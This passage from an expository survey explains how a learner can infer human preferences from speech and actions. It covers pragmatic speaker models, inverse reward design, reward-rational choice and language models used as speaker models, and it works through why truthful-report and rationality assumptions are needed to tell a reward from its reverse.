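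People weighed both aims in the first experiment. In the second, where the aims conflicted, they traded them off by degrees rather than putting either first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, which re-implements the model in code, lists the fitted values of λ for people who had no special instructions as 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. Steering people towards truth lowered λ to 0.35 and 0.15, and steering them towards relevance raised it to 0.85 and 0.90. These values depend on the units (a mushroom can be worth up to 3 points, while truth counts for 1), so a λ of 0.55 does not mean that people are 55% helpful.

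This is in tension with the earlier finding that guides almost never exaggerated. The available choices probably explain part of the difference. The guides in the 2022 study could usually find something both true and useful to say. In the second 2023 experiment, the only alternative to a useful falsehood was silence, and many people chose the falsehood. So a machine should trust a description more when the speaker could have said something both true and useful. For example, if Ruth has one chance to stop an assistant from buying carrot cake, she may say she hates it when she only likes it less than lemon cake.

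A speaker with 0 < λ < 1 is also more useful to learn from than one who cares only about rewards. When she says "spotted is +1", the listener learns that spots are relevant to his choice and can lean towards believing the number. If she cared only about truth, he would learn the number but couldn't infer anything from her decision to mention spots, because U_truth gives all true statements the same score.

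### Choosing flights

Unlike the mushroom guides, who choose from a menu, people make requests in their own words. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a speaker model for unrestricted English in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. Suppose a customer's best option is an expensive JetBlue flight and she says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." Her choice alone suggests that she likes JetBlue, or expensive flights, or both. Her wording also suggests that she chose it for the airline, since she could have identified the same flight by its price. She may still prefer cheap flights, other things being equal.

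Their model combines two speakers:

S₁(u | θ, M) = α × p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ)

θ is the customer's reward function and M is the set of flights on offer. The action-eliciting speaker, p_action, picks the best flight in M and chooses words that would lead a listener to book it. The reward-describing speaker, p_reward, describes her preferences without regard to the flights on offer. The weight α measures how nearsighted the customer is, as 1/H does in the mushroom game. But Sumers and colleagues weigh present and future in one speaker's utility, so that she looks for a remark that serves both, whereas Lin and colleagues average the two speakers' probabilities, as if the customer sometimes spoke with one aim and sometimes with the other.

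To collect data, they paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as customer and assistant. The customer received invented preferences over eight features of a flight, such as price, airline and number of stops. In the first round both players saw three flights and the customer described the one she wanted. In later rounds, with new flights each time, the assistant could either guess her choice or ask for another description, and earned more points for guessing correctly without help. The customer therefore had a reason to reveal what she liked in general. The pairs produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some described a single option ("i like the flight that is $64"), others listed several preferences, and many did both.

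The test was to predict the customer's best flight in each of 1,000 random sets of three flights that she had never discussed. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Model | Correct choices in new sets |
|---|---|
| Action-eliciting speaker only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward-describing speaker only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of three features out of eight | 60.2% |

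These 2022 results come from BERT, a small language model by present standards, so they are weak evidence of what current systems could do. The comparison between the speakers is more likely to still hold. A learner that uses an utterance only to infer an action loses much of the information in it. The action-eliciting speaker contributes more in later rounds, because people keep mentioning the same strong preferences, while each flight they choose carries some information about all eight features.

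Lin and colleagues found no improvement when the reward-describing speaker also reasoned about what a listener would infer. The mushroom guides' descriptions gave a similar result, so both studies suggest taking plain statements of preference fairly literally. It is harder to tell whether a statement describes a general preference or only identifies an option. A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may simply be identifying a flight. Always using whichever speaker model worked better for a given round would raise accuracy to 62.9%, but this would require knowing the answer in advance.

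For evaluation, Lin and colleagues set aside the 91 highest-scoring games, in which customer and assistant had understood each other best. This choice favours the cooperative assumption because vague or careless customers are underrepresented, and the model may do worse with them.

### Reward functions, demonstrations and off switches

Language is only one of the signals to which this kind of inference applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier applied it to a designer who writes a reward function for a machine, in *Inverse Reward Design*, of 2017. A designer usually has particular situations in mind and writes numbers that lead to good behaviour there. Their machine treats those numbers as a proxy for what she wants, and assumes that she was likely to write the proxy w̃ to the extent that it works well in the setting M she had in mind:

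P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M)

Bayes' rule then gives a probability to each possible true reward function w. Suppose a designer has seen only patches of red and blue mushrooms, and writes 0 for red, −2 for blue and, without thinking about it, 0 for green. A machine that takes her numbers literally assigns green mushrooms a value of zero. A machine using inverse reward design infers that she would have written the same numbers whatever green was worth, so it remains uncertain about green mushrooms and can be careful when it first encounters one.

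The mushroom guide does nearly the same job in words as a reward designer does in numbers. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) show in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* that present utility is the same objective that a reward designer maximises. They also show that a pragmatic listener performs inverse reward design on the guide's remark if he knows her horizon, meaning which settings she has in mind. The guide differs from the designer in that she can talk about mushrooms that are not there, whereas the designer's numbers are reliable only for the setting she considered. Another difference is that the listener isn't told the guide's horizon and must guess it. In the paper's simulations, a listener who assumed a long horizon when the guide was thinking only of the current patch did worse than one who took her literally.

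In 2020 Jeon, Milli and Dragan generalised the idea under the name reward-rational choice. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice c from a set of options, where each option stands for some behaviour ψ(c) by the machine:

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

In a comparison, a person chooses between the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, she chooses among all the behaviours she could have demonstrated, and in an instruction, among all those she could have asked for. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen a robot that stops over one that carries on, and under the formula this is evidence that carrying on was worse. Like the other models here, this one assumes a positive β, which means that people are more likely to choose the option they prefer.

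Jeon and colleagues also apply the reward-rational choice formula to a person's choice of one kind of feedback over another, since that choice can be informative. The listener who infers the horizon similarly learns from the guide's choice to instruct rather than describe. But reward-rational choice interprets an utterance only through the behaviour it stands for. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" count as the same evidence if they pick out the same flight, so the method misses the preference that Lin and colleagues recover from the wording.

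### Language models as speaker models

All of these models need the probability of an utterance given what the speaker wants, and so far researchers have had to specify the alternative utterances to calculate it. Sumers and colleagues gave their guides a menu of utterances. Lin and colleagues let customers write freely but calculated probabilities over a fixed set of short utterances from their training data. A large language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so it can in principle replace the list. The learner describes a possible speaker in a prompt, uses the model to estimate how likely that speaker would be to say the words it heard, and repeats this for each hypothesis about the speaker.

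*Language and Experience* (2025) uses the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B as its speaker model. The learner has to work out the rules and rewards of an unfamiliar game, and gets advice from other players. For each theory of the game, the language model estimates the probability that a player who believed it would give this advice. The paper concedes that these probabilities do not accurately describe human speakers. It argues that only the differences between theories matter, since Bayes' rule cancels any factor they all share. That is correct, but errors that favour one theory over another do not cancel, for instance if the language model underestimates how likely people are to warn about certain dangers.

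*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) applies the method to bargaining. A negotiator has six possible orders of priority, and after each turn a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores how well her words fit each one. The system then shrinks and caps the scores before updating its probabilities, which limits how far one remark can move the estimate. The paper does not claim that a score is the calibrated probability of the utterance, and it calls the method Bayesian only because it has hypotheses, a prior and an update rule.

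Shopping assistants pose the same problem with many more hypotheses. *Where and What* (2026) presents a system that recommends items in conversation, where the hidden variable is the item the customer is looking for. The paper describes the exact probability of a customer's remarks as intractable because she could say too many things, so it uses a language model to simulate how customers with different goals would talk.

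*QuickLAP* (2025) learns from physical corrections and spoken comments together. It does not model the probability of the words, on the grounds that this is infeasible. Instead, one language model identifies which features of the robot's behaviour a comment is about, and a second estimates how far the comment should shift the weight on each. The system then treats the estimated shift as a noisy measurement of what the person wants. This makes the arithmetic easy, but the formula no longer accounts for why the person chose these words over others, and the language models may or may not take that into account.

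These papers are better evidence that the calculation is feasible than that language models describe speakers correctly. Testing the second point would mean comparing the model's probabilities with what people with known preferences say, as the mushroom experiment did. In 2024, Liu and colleagues put several language models through the mushroom tasks and fitted λ to their answers. Reasoning step by step before answering raised λ from 0.50 to 0.85 in Mixtral Instruct but left it near 0.35 in GPT-4. Those models are now old, but the results give some reason for caution because they show that the same request can produce quite different speakers depending on the model and the prompt.

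The prompt also relies on assumptions that the older formulas made explicit. *Language and Experience* asks a language model what a player who believes a theory would say, which assumes that she is sincere. It then treats her words as evidence that the theory is true, which assumes that her beliefs tend to be accurate. If she had misunderstood the game, the learner would adopt her mistake, and the language model's probabilities would not reveal it.

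## How assuming truthful reports rules out the reversed reward

All the speaker formulas so far set β above zero. This assumption about how people talk is what lets a learner tell a reward function from its exact opposite.

Unless the learner assumes that reports are truthful, what people say is just more behaviour to explain. Suppose Ruth chooses lemon cake on her birthday and says, "I prefer lemon to chocolate." Her policy π covers what she says as well as what she does, so the reversed pair predicts the sentence too. On the reversed account, Ruth prefers chocolate and wants people to know it, but fails to choose it or say so. If the learner asks whether she meant what she said and she says yes, both pairs predict that answer. Further questions don't help, because they only reveal more of π, and the two pairs agree on all of it.

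### A rule for how the planner speaks

The learner can break the tie by splitting the planner into two halves and fixing one in advance. The action half turns Ruth's reward function into what she does, and the speech half turns it into what she says about her wants. The learner leaves the action half free and gives the speech half one rule. When someone asks whether she would rather have A or B, she answers "A" if R(A) > R(B), "B" if R(B) > R(A), and "I don't mind" if the two are equal. This rule combines sincerity and accuracy, and it assumes shared meaning.

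−p breaks this rule whenever p obeys it. By definition, −p with reward −R says whatever p says with R. If R ranks lemon above chocolate, both say "lemon". But −R ranks chocolate above lemon, so the rule requires −p to say "chocolate". The reversed pair therefore breaks the rule as soon as Ruth states any preference. The symmetry that Armstrong and Mindermann found requires a learner that allows −p whenever it allows p, so it does not apply here.

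The degenerate pairs need a small change before the rule can test them. In their original form, they explain Ruth's words the same way they explain her actions, for instance by giving her a reward of 1 for saying whatever she says. In the changed version, they can explain only her actions this way, and her words must follow from how R ranks the options.

| Explanation of Ruth | How it ranks her options | What rules it out |
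|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | All equal | Any stated preference |
| Reversed pair | Opposite to the correct ranking | Any stated preference |
| Greedy | Whatever she does comes first | Regret about something she did |
| Anti-greedy | Whatever she does comes last | Endorsement of something she did |

The greedy explanation is harder to rule out than the first two. Ruth takes cake in the canteen every evening, so it assigns cake a reward of 1 and fruit a reward of 0, which is consistent with her saying she is glad she had the cake. Her saying she should have had the fruit rules it out only if she regrets the choice itself, since she might wish she had taken fruit only because the cake turned out to be stale. *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017) draws this distinction and suggests that regret about actions ("I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it!") leads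 people to see themselves as partly irrational.

The anti-greedy explanation fits a person who regrets every choice, but a single endorsement rules it out. A learner therefore needs mixed reports, such as Ruth regretting the canteen cake but being happy with the birthday cake. If she regrets cake whenever she takes cake and fruit whenever she takes fruit, no fixed reward function satisfies the truthful-reporting rule, and the learner can conclude that either the rule or the assumption of a fixed reward is wrong.

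The action half of the planner is still unconstrained, so a smaller version of the impossibility result remains. For every reward function that agrees with Ruth's reports, there is a planner that speaks truthfully and acts exactly as she does. So far, the learner knows what she wants only from her words, and it uses her actions to identify where she fails to act on those wants. If her reports rank fruit above cake and she takes cake in the canteen, the learner treats her choice as a planning mistake.

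### Reports that are sometimes false

Nobody reports her wants perfectly, so suppose each report is true with probability 1 − ε. The learner compares R with −R and starts with no preference between them. Ruth makes n statements, all true under R and therefore all false under −R. If her errors are independent, the odds in favour of R are

(1 − ε)ⁿ : εⁿ

If each report has probability ε = 0.1 of being wrong, one report favours R over −R by 9 to 1, and three that agree favour it by 729 to 1. At ε = 0.4, three reports favour R by only about 3.4 to 1, and at ε = 0.5 they give no information. At ε = 0.9, the same three reports favour −R by 729 to 1, because reports that are nearly always wrong are as informative as reports that are nearly always right.

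The learner therefore needs to know whether ε is above or below one half, and it can't learn this from Ruth's reports. Suppose its prior over ε is symmetric about one half, with equal weight on 0.1 and 0.9, for example. Under R, the probability of the three statements is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 0.365. Under −R, it is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, which is also 0.365. The odds are 1 to 1, and would still be 1 to 1 after a hundred statements. Ruth's consistency is evidence that ε is far from one half, but not of whether it is above or below.

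A prior that favours trust breaks the tie, but the odds for R can never exceed the learner's initial odds that Ruth is reliable. If the learner gives 60% to ε = 0.1 and 40% to ε = 0.9, three agreeing reports raise the odds for R to just under 1.5 to 1, which is also the limit however many more reports agree. With 99% and 1%, three reports give about 87 to 1 and the limit is 99 to 1. The figure of 729 to 1 comes from a learner that was already certain Ruth was reliable.

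It also matters whether Ruth's errors are independent. If she is wrong about chocolate because she last tasted it as a child, she will make the same error all three times we ask. If her errors always repeat like this, three reports give no more evidence than one, and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

Researchers who collect labels from many anonymous workers make a similar assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that honest annotators do better than random guessing. It describes this as fairly standard, since the assumption helps researchers estimate each annotator's reliability and combine the labels.

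### The sign of β

The speaker who wants to maximise the listener's reward has the same symmetry, and here it follows from the algebra of the mushroom game. Sumers and colleagues write the reward of a mushroom a as w · φ(a), where w is again the list of feature values and φ(a) marks which features the mushroom has. Present utility then becomes

U_present(u | s, w) = Σₐ π(a | u, s) × (w · φ(a)) = w · Σₐ π(a | u, s) φ(a)

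The last sum describes the average features of the mushroom he takes. It does not depend on w, because the tourist doesn't know w and acts only on what he has heard. Future utility and the speaker's overall utility are averages of such terms, so for any horizon the utility is w · ψ(u), where ψ(u) is a list of numbers that depends on the words and the situation but not on the true values. The speaker formula becomes

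S₁(u | w) = exp(β w · ψ(u)) / Σᵤ′ exp(β w · ψ(u′))

If we replace β with −β and w with −w, every term stays the same because (−β)(−w) = βw, so the probability of every remark in every patch also stays the same.

One guide values green at +2, blue at −2 and spots at +1, and wants the tourist to do well. A second guide has the opposite values, with green at −2, blue at +2 and spots at −1, and wants him to do badly. In a patch with a red spotted, a red solid and a blue striped mushroom, both guides say "Take the red spotted one", the first because she values it most and the second because she values it least. A learner that gave both signs of β equal weight would end up with an average value of zero for every feature, however many remarks it heard.

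So β > 0 is the normative assumption in these models. It usually appears as part of the notation, and Sumers and colleagues state it in half a sentence when they introduce the formula. They could have checked it, because they set the mushrooms' values themselves and could compare what the guides said with those values, as they did when choosing the size of β. We can't check the assumption this way for Ruth, because we have nothing to compare her words about her own wants with.

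Giving the speaker a separate desire to tell the truth, as in the 2023 mushroom experiments, weakens the symmetry but doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Suppose a guide cares only about truth and spots are worth +1. Only one of the five possible values is true, so an honest guide keeps saying "+1". In the reversed case, spots are worth −1 and β is negative, so the guide prefers falsehoods. She could say "+1", but "+2", "0" and "−2" are also false, so her answers would scatter over all four. A learner that hears "+1" every time therefore has evidence that β is positive. But a guide who always states the exact negative of the value would be just as consistent as the honest one. No β in the formula describes her, so a learner that uses the formula excludes her by assumption.

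### Trusting a majority

A learner with many informants can make a weaker assumption, that most of them are reliable. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a single reward function R from several experts, each of whom compares pairs of behaviours. Expert k prefers behaviour i to behaviour j with probability σ(αₖ(R(i) − R(j))), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The trust αₖ is positive for a reliable expert, near zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who systematically gives the opposite answer. The method learns R and all the αₖ together, and can invert a contrary expert's answers and use them.

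Reversing the signs of the reward R and every αₖ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the experts' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine R up to its scale, an added constant and its sign. Getting the scale or constant wrong is harmless, but a machine that gets the sign wrong pursues the opposite of what people want.

They solve this by starting with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in all experts, so the first step of learning amounts to a vote. In simulations with three reliable experts and one contrary one, this found the correct sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three contrary ones, it found the wrong sign in all 200. A version that started from a large random reward was right 36% of the time with the mostly reliable group and 62.5% with the mostly contrary one. Both methods used comparisons from the same kinds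 of expert, so the starting point decided the sign. Across all 66 possible mixes of reliable, random and contrary experts in a group of ten, the voting method was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered contrary ones, and was close to chance when they tied.

The majority vote works because all the experts report on the same reward, but each person has their own cake preferences, so there is no majority to consult about them. A colleague whose tastes are the reverse of Ruth's gives the same answers as someone who shares her tastes and always lies about them, so a method that assumes a common reward would invert his honest answers.

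### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong (2017), in *Normative assumptions: regret*, adopts the assumption that feelings and expressions of regret carry information about a person's true reward. His example leaves the planner's way of speaking open, and this has a cost. A person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says that she is happy or unhappy with the gift. She says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. Her reward has four parts, any of which may be negative:

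- a, the extra value of getting the sword instead of the iPhone;
- b, the value of saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever she received;
- c, a further value of saying "happy" if she received the sword;
- d, a further value of saying "happy" if she received the iPhone.

At this stage, the words are actions with rewards of their own and have no meaning. Armstrong considers two planners, a fully rational p and a fully anti-rational −p. If she is rational, saying "happy" after the sword requires b + c ≥ 0, and saying "unhappy" after the iPhone requires b + d ≤ 0, so c ≥ −b ≥ d. If she is anti-rational, the inequalities reverse and c ≤ −b ≤ d. Neither condition depends on a, so her words alone are not enough to determine which gift she prefers.

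Assuming that her expressions of regret are truthful adds the condition a ≥ 0, which means that she wants the sword at least as much as the iPhone. But −p still fits, because an anti-rational person could want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail to lie. The learner is therefore right about the gift but may be wrong about everything else. If it believes that she is anti-rational, it will infer the opposite of what she wants from any choice she doesn't explain. For example, if she drinks tea every morning and never comments on it, the learner will conclude that she wants coffee.

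Suppose she can also act to make the sword more or less likely. If she tries to get it and then says she is happy with it, she is rational about gifts. The anti-rational explanation then works only if the planner has two parts, one that pursues gifts competently and one that is anti-rational in speech. That is more complicated than one rational planner for both, so a preference for simple explanations now favours the rational account. That preference could not rule out the original reversed pair, which was as simple as the correct one. Armstrong expects the advantage of the rational account to grow over repeated variants of the experiment, but this happens only if the rival explanations need new exceptions as variants accumulate. A planner that is "rational in deeds, anti-rational in words" needs only one extra rule, so the preference against it stays small.

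The gain also shrinks if the truth of a report depends on context. The person may be thanking a beloved but formal relative who has just given her the present, or may really be talking about something else. A learner then needs a long description to cover every context in which regret is genuine, so simplicity no longer clearly favours the sensible explanation. Armstrong says the assumption is "kinda" right. He thinks it helps somewhat if stated regret is often correct, but that a learner also needs other assumptions, or it will only learn to minimise regret.

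He also holds that a normative assumption helps to define a person's reward. On that view, no one could measure ε in the earlier calculation as an error rate, because without such assumptions there is no fact for the reports to get wrong. A reader objected that this presupposes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no facts about value independent of people's attitudes, and that a realist could also accept the need for such assumptions. A realist would say that ε has a true value, but she could not find it from Ruth's words and actions either, so the learner needs the assumption whichever view is right.

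### Other statements, and lies about facts

If a learner may trust regret, it might trust other statements about wants too. Armstrong considers this in *Answers, emotions, and narratives*, and notes that people lie, mislead and leave things out. Training the learner on statements that people have labelled true or false would require it to trust the labellers instead of the speakers, because the labels are human statements too. In the earlier calculation, each labeller would have their own ε. If the learner's prior on that ε is also symmetric about one half, a label that calls Ruth's statement true leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

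*Using lying to detect human values* (2018) suggests getting outside evidence by training a machine to recognise lies about facts an observer can check, such as whether the cake contains nuts, and then applying it to what people say about their values. This requires a different normative assumption, that lying about values resembles lying about facts. Armstrong supports this assumption by arguing that people's values feel like facts to them, so misreporting either triggers the same hesitations and grimaces.

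The proposal would let the learner estimate how often Ruth is insincere, but not how often she is wrong. A commenter pointed out that people who claim values they plainly lack usually believe what they say, so most would pass the test. The learner would still have to assume that sincere people are right about their own wants more often than not.

### Reading the program instead of the words

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a normative assumption that doesn't involve speech. They return to Alice, the poker player who calls either because she wants the money or because she wants Bob to win it, but this time the learner can see the procedure that produced her decision. In one version, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both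 procedures lead her to call in this hand, but the first clearly fits someone who wants the money and the second someone who wants Bob to have it.

This works only if the quantities in the procedure mean what their labels suggest. Suppose the number labelled "chance that Alice wins" in the second procedure is really her estimate of the chance that Bob wins. She then calls when Bob looks likely to lose, so she wants money and judges her opponent by his manner. Changing that one label reverses her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of symbol grounding, which is how symbols inside a system come to refer to things outside it. A human brain does not come with labels, but reports could supply some. If Alice says "I think I'll win" whenever a certain pattern appears in her brain, a learner can label the pattern, but only by again assuming that she speaks truthfully.

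### Topics nobody mentions, and how much people care

Truthful reports constrain the reward only for the things people talk about. If Ruth ranks twenty cakes and never mentions the canteen's opening hours, her reports are consistent with a reward function in which she wants the canteen to close. To infer anything about the opening hours, the learner must assume that her preferences about things she hasn't mentioned are related to her preferences about things she has. The mushroom game does this by making each reward a sum of feature values, so a remark about one green mushroom is evidence about all green mushrooms.

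Even with that assumption, the learner may not get the comparisons it needs. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that a learner that passively receives comparisons can learn to predict further answers of the same kind. For many distributions of questions, however, it cannot recover the feature values, even if every answer is correct. Suppose the cakes people ask Ruth about always differ greatly in sweetness, which matters to her far more than nuts. Sweetness will decide all her answers, so a learner can predict them without finding out whether she minds nuts. To find out, it needs to ask about two equally sweet cakes, one with nuts. The paper also proves that a learner that chooses its own questions can recover the feature values efficiently.

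Perfectly truthful comparisons also don't show how strongly Ruth prefers one cake to another. Suppose she ranks lemon above chocolate and chocolate above carrot. Rewards of 3, 2.5 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do 10, 2.5 and 1. The ranking is enough for an assistant that only has to pick the best cake in view. But if the assistant can either buy chocolate or order from a shop that is equally likely to send lemon or carrot, chocolate is better under the first set of rewards (2.5 against an average of 2) and the gamble is better under the second (an average of 5.5 against 2.5). More comparisons between single cakes would never settle which choice is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards each kind of data leaves indistinguishable, and how much the remaining ambiguity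 matters for a given task.

Errors can show how strong people's preferences are, provided that people make more errors when they care less. Under the logistic formula, if Ruth says that she prefers lemon to chocolate 73% of the time and lemon to carrot 95% of the time, the reward gap between lemon and carrot is about three times the gap between lemon and chocolate. If ε is the same for every question, we can't infer the relative sizes of the gaps from her errors. Even the logistic formula gives only β multiplied by the gap, so a figure of 73% may come from a mild preference that she reports reliably or a strong one that she reports erratically.

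*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses payments to separate β from the strength of a person's preferences. It assumes that β is positive but unknown for each person, and that people value a payment at its face value. People then compare options that come with different payments. Suppose Ruth favours lemon cake over chocolate 73% of the time, and adding a pound to the chocolate brings this down to 50%. Lemon is then worth a pound more to her than chocolate, and β is 1 per pound. Payments could also reveal the sign of β, since a person who favours an option more often when it comes with a larger payment either has a positive β or dislikes money. Ruling out a dislike of money is another normative assumption, though few people would dispute it. Measuring preferences in pounds is a problem when an assistant orders one cake for Ruth and a poorer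 colleague, because a pound may mean more to him than to her.

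## Inference from speech and action together

A person's choices and her words both depend on what she wants, so a learner that has both can use each to interpret the other. So far the learner has relied on Ruth's reports and left the way she acts unconstrained. It can also model both. It then has one reward function R and two planners: an action planner that turns R into what she does, and a speech planner that turns the same R into what she says about her wants. After seeing an action a and hearing an utterance u, it calculates

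P(R | a, u) ∝ P(a | R) × P(u | R) × P(R)

P(a | R) is the probability that someone with reward function R would take action a, and P(u | R) is the probability that they would say u. If Ruth's choice of cake favours lemon over chocolate by 4 to 1, and her words favour lemon by 9 to 1, together they favour it by 36 to 1.

Multiplying the two assumes that, given what Ruth wants, her words don't depend on her action. People break this assumption when they justify their choices afterwards. If Ruth picks up the lemon cake by accident and then calls it her favourite to avoid looking careless, her words add no evidence beyond her choice, and 36 to 1 is too high. The exact formula replaces P(u | R) with P(u | a, R), but the learner then needs a model of how people explain what they have just done.

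### Agreement leaves two explanations

Suppose Ruth takes lemon cake over chocolate and says she prefers lemon. A rational actor takes the cake she prefers, and an anti-rational actor takes the other. An honest speaker reports her real preference, and a lying speaker, in this simple model, always reports the opposite.

| | Honest speaker | Lying speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | She wants lemon | Contradiction: her choice implies lemon, her words imply chocolate |
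| Anti-rational actor | Contradiction: her choice implies chocolate, her words imply lemon | She wants chocolate |

Two explanations remain, the sensible pair (rational, honest, R) and the reversed pair (anti-rational, lying, −R), where R ranks lemon above chocolate. Assuming she is honest rules out the reversed pair, so she wants lemon and acts rationally. Assuming instead that she acts rationally leads to the same answer. As Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions*, a learner can build such an assumption into its prior or apply it as an extra update when she speaks, with the same result.

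If Ruth takes lemon but says she prefers chocolate, two explanations fit the evidence, and the learner's choice between them depends on whether it trusts her words or her actions. If it trusts her words, it concludes that she wants chocolate and chose badly, and if it trusts her actions, it concludes that she wants lemon and lied about it.

Real people are less regular than this. Suppose Ruth's choices go against her preference with probability ε_a and her reports with probability ε_s, independently. If q is the share of cake choices on which her words and actions agree, then

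2q − 1 = (1 − 2ε_a)(1 − 2ε_s)

Suppose a person is choosing between two options, her words and actions err independently, and they agree 74% of the time. Error rates of 20% for actions and 10% for words fit this, because both would be right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time. Rates of 26% and zero also fit, and so do 80% and 90%, which describe someone who usually does and says the opposite of what she wants. A learner that assumes her words are wrong 10% of the time can infer that her actions are wrong 20% of the time, which it couldn't learn from her actions alone.

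A third source of evidence with independent errors removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose Ruth's expression when she tastes two cakes favours the one she chose 65% of the time and the one she named 70% of the time. Only two sets of error rates now fit: 20% for actions, 10% for words and 25% for expressions, or 80%, 90% and 75%. To choose between them, the learner still has to assume that at least one source is right more often than not.

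### A smoker who wants to quit

A report can reveal a flaw in someone's planning without mentioning it. Joan smokes on nine out of ten evenings when there are cigarettes on the table, and says that she wants to quit. Suppose the probability that she smokes on such an evening is

P(smoke) = σ(r + b)

where σ is the logistic function. Here r is her reward for smoking minus her reward for not smoking, and b is the pull of cigarettes within reach. The pull is part of her planner, so it changes what she does and not what she wants. To keep the example small, let r be +2 (she wants to smoke) or −2 (she wants to quit), and let b be 0 or 4. The learner starts with a probability of 25% for each combination. It assumes that what she says about quitting is true 90% of the time, which allows for both lies and honest mistakes, such as a false belief about what smoking does to her.

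| Explanation of Joan | Chance of smoking | After her actions | After her words | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to smoke, no pull | 88% | 48% | 5% | 10% |
| Wants to quit, strong pull | 88% | 48% | 45% | 89% |
| Wants to smoke, strong pull | 99.8% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Wants to quit, no pull | 12% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

Joan's actions leave the learner almost evenly split on whether she wants to quit smoking and on whether the pull of cigarettes is strong. Her words make it 90% sure that she wants to quit, but give it no information about the pull. Together, her actions and words make it 89% sure that she wants to quit and 90% sure that the pull is strong. An assistant could then help by keeping cigarettes out of the house instead of buying more. If Joan also called last night's cigarette a mistake, that would be further evidence that the pull is strong.

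The learner would still need her words even if it also watched her on evenings when she has no cigarettes. Suppose she goes out to buy some on about one such evening in ten. We would expect this if she wants to quit, since there are no cigarettes nearby to tempt her and σ(−2) is 12%. We would also expect it if she wants to smoke but the trip to the shop lowers her utility by 4, since σ(2 − 4) is 12% too. The learner can't tell a weakness for nearby cigarettes from a dislike of walking unless it knows what she wants.

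Her words and actions conflict, and the two leading explanations predict what she does in the evenings equally well. The learner's confidence that she wants to quit therefore depends on how reliable it assumes her words to be. It is 59% sure that she wants to quit if it expects her reports to be true 60% of the time, and 99% sure if it expects them to be true 99% of the time.

A learner that ignores the pull of temptation concludes instead that she wants to smoke. It treats each evening as a noisily rational choice, so the ten evenings favour wanting to smoke by about 9 million to 1. Her statement only reduces the odds to about 1 million to 1, and she would need eight independent statements to outweigh the evenings. Even with a fair estimate of her honesty, this learner can conclude that she is lying, because its model of her actions doesn't include temptation.

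### Instructions and actions in a maze

The joint likelihood predicts human judgements well when speakers are honest. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, using animations of a person and a robot in a maze. The person wants one of four coloured gems, and some gems are behind locked doors that open only with a key of the same colour. The robot can fetch keys and open doors but can't take gems. The person starts by giving an instruction, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

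For each gem, the model computes a plan for the team and picks out the robot's steps. GPT-3, a large language model, estimates how likely the person is to give this instruction if she has those steps in mind. The model multiplies that probability by the probability of each move the team makes under the plan. It treats the person and the robot as one agent with a shared goal, which avoids modelling what each thinks the other is thinking.

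Ying and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios and recruited 120 people to judge which gem the team wanted. Half saw the instructions and half saw only the movements. The table shows the average probability that people and the model gave to the correct gem.

| | Before any move | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions and actions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
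| People, instructions and actions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The instruction narrows the options early, often to two gems, and the movements then show which one it is. The model's judgements correlated at 0.965 with those of people who saw the instructions, and at 0.87 when the model did not use the instructions.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up that puts the learner in the robot's role, where it has to help. The system, CLIPS, was tested on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated household. In the mazes, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 using instructions and actions together, 0.55 using only instructions and 0.31 using only actions. The 100 people who judged the same mazes averaged 0.67. The household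 figures for CLIPS were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. Versions that used only one source took about 1.3 to 1.7 times as many steps to reach the goal as the full system.

Speech and action often each supply information that the other leaves out. In one maze, the person asks for a red key when there are three red keys, and her movements show which gem she is heading for and therefore which key she needs. In the household, someone puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant infers that she wants three of each.

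A learner that also acts must avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. If a robot has stood still and looks for the shared plan that best explains the team's actions, including its own, it will favour goals for which the person needs no help and keep standing still. CLIPS therefore leaves the robot's own actions out of the likelihood and learns only from what the person does and says.

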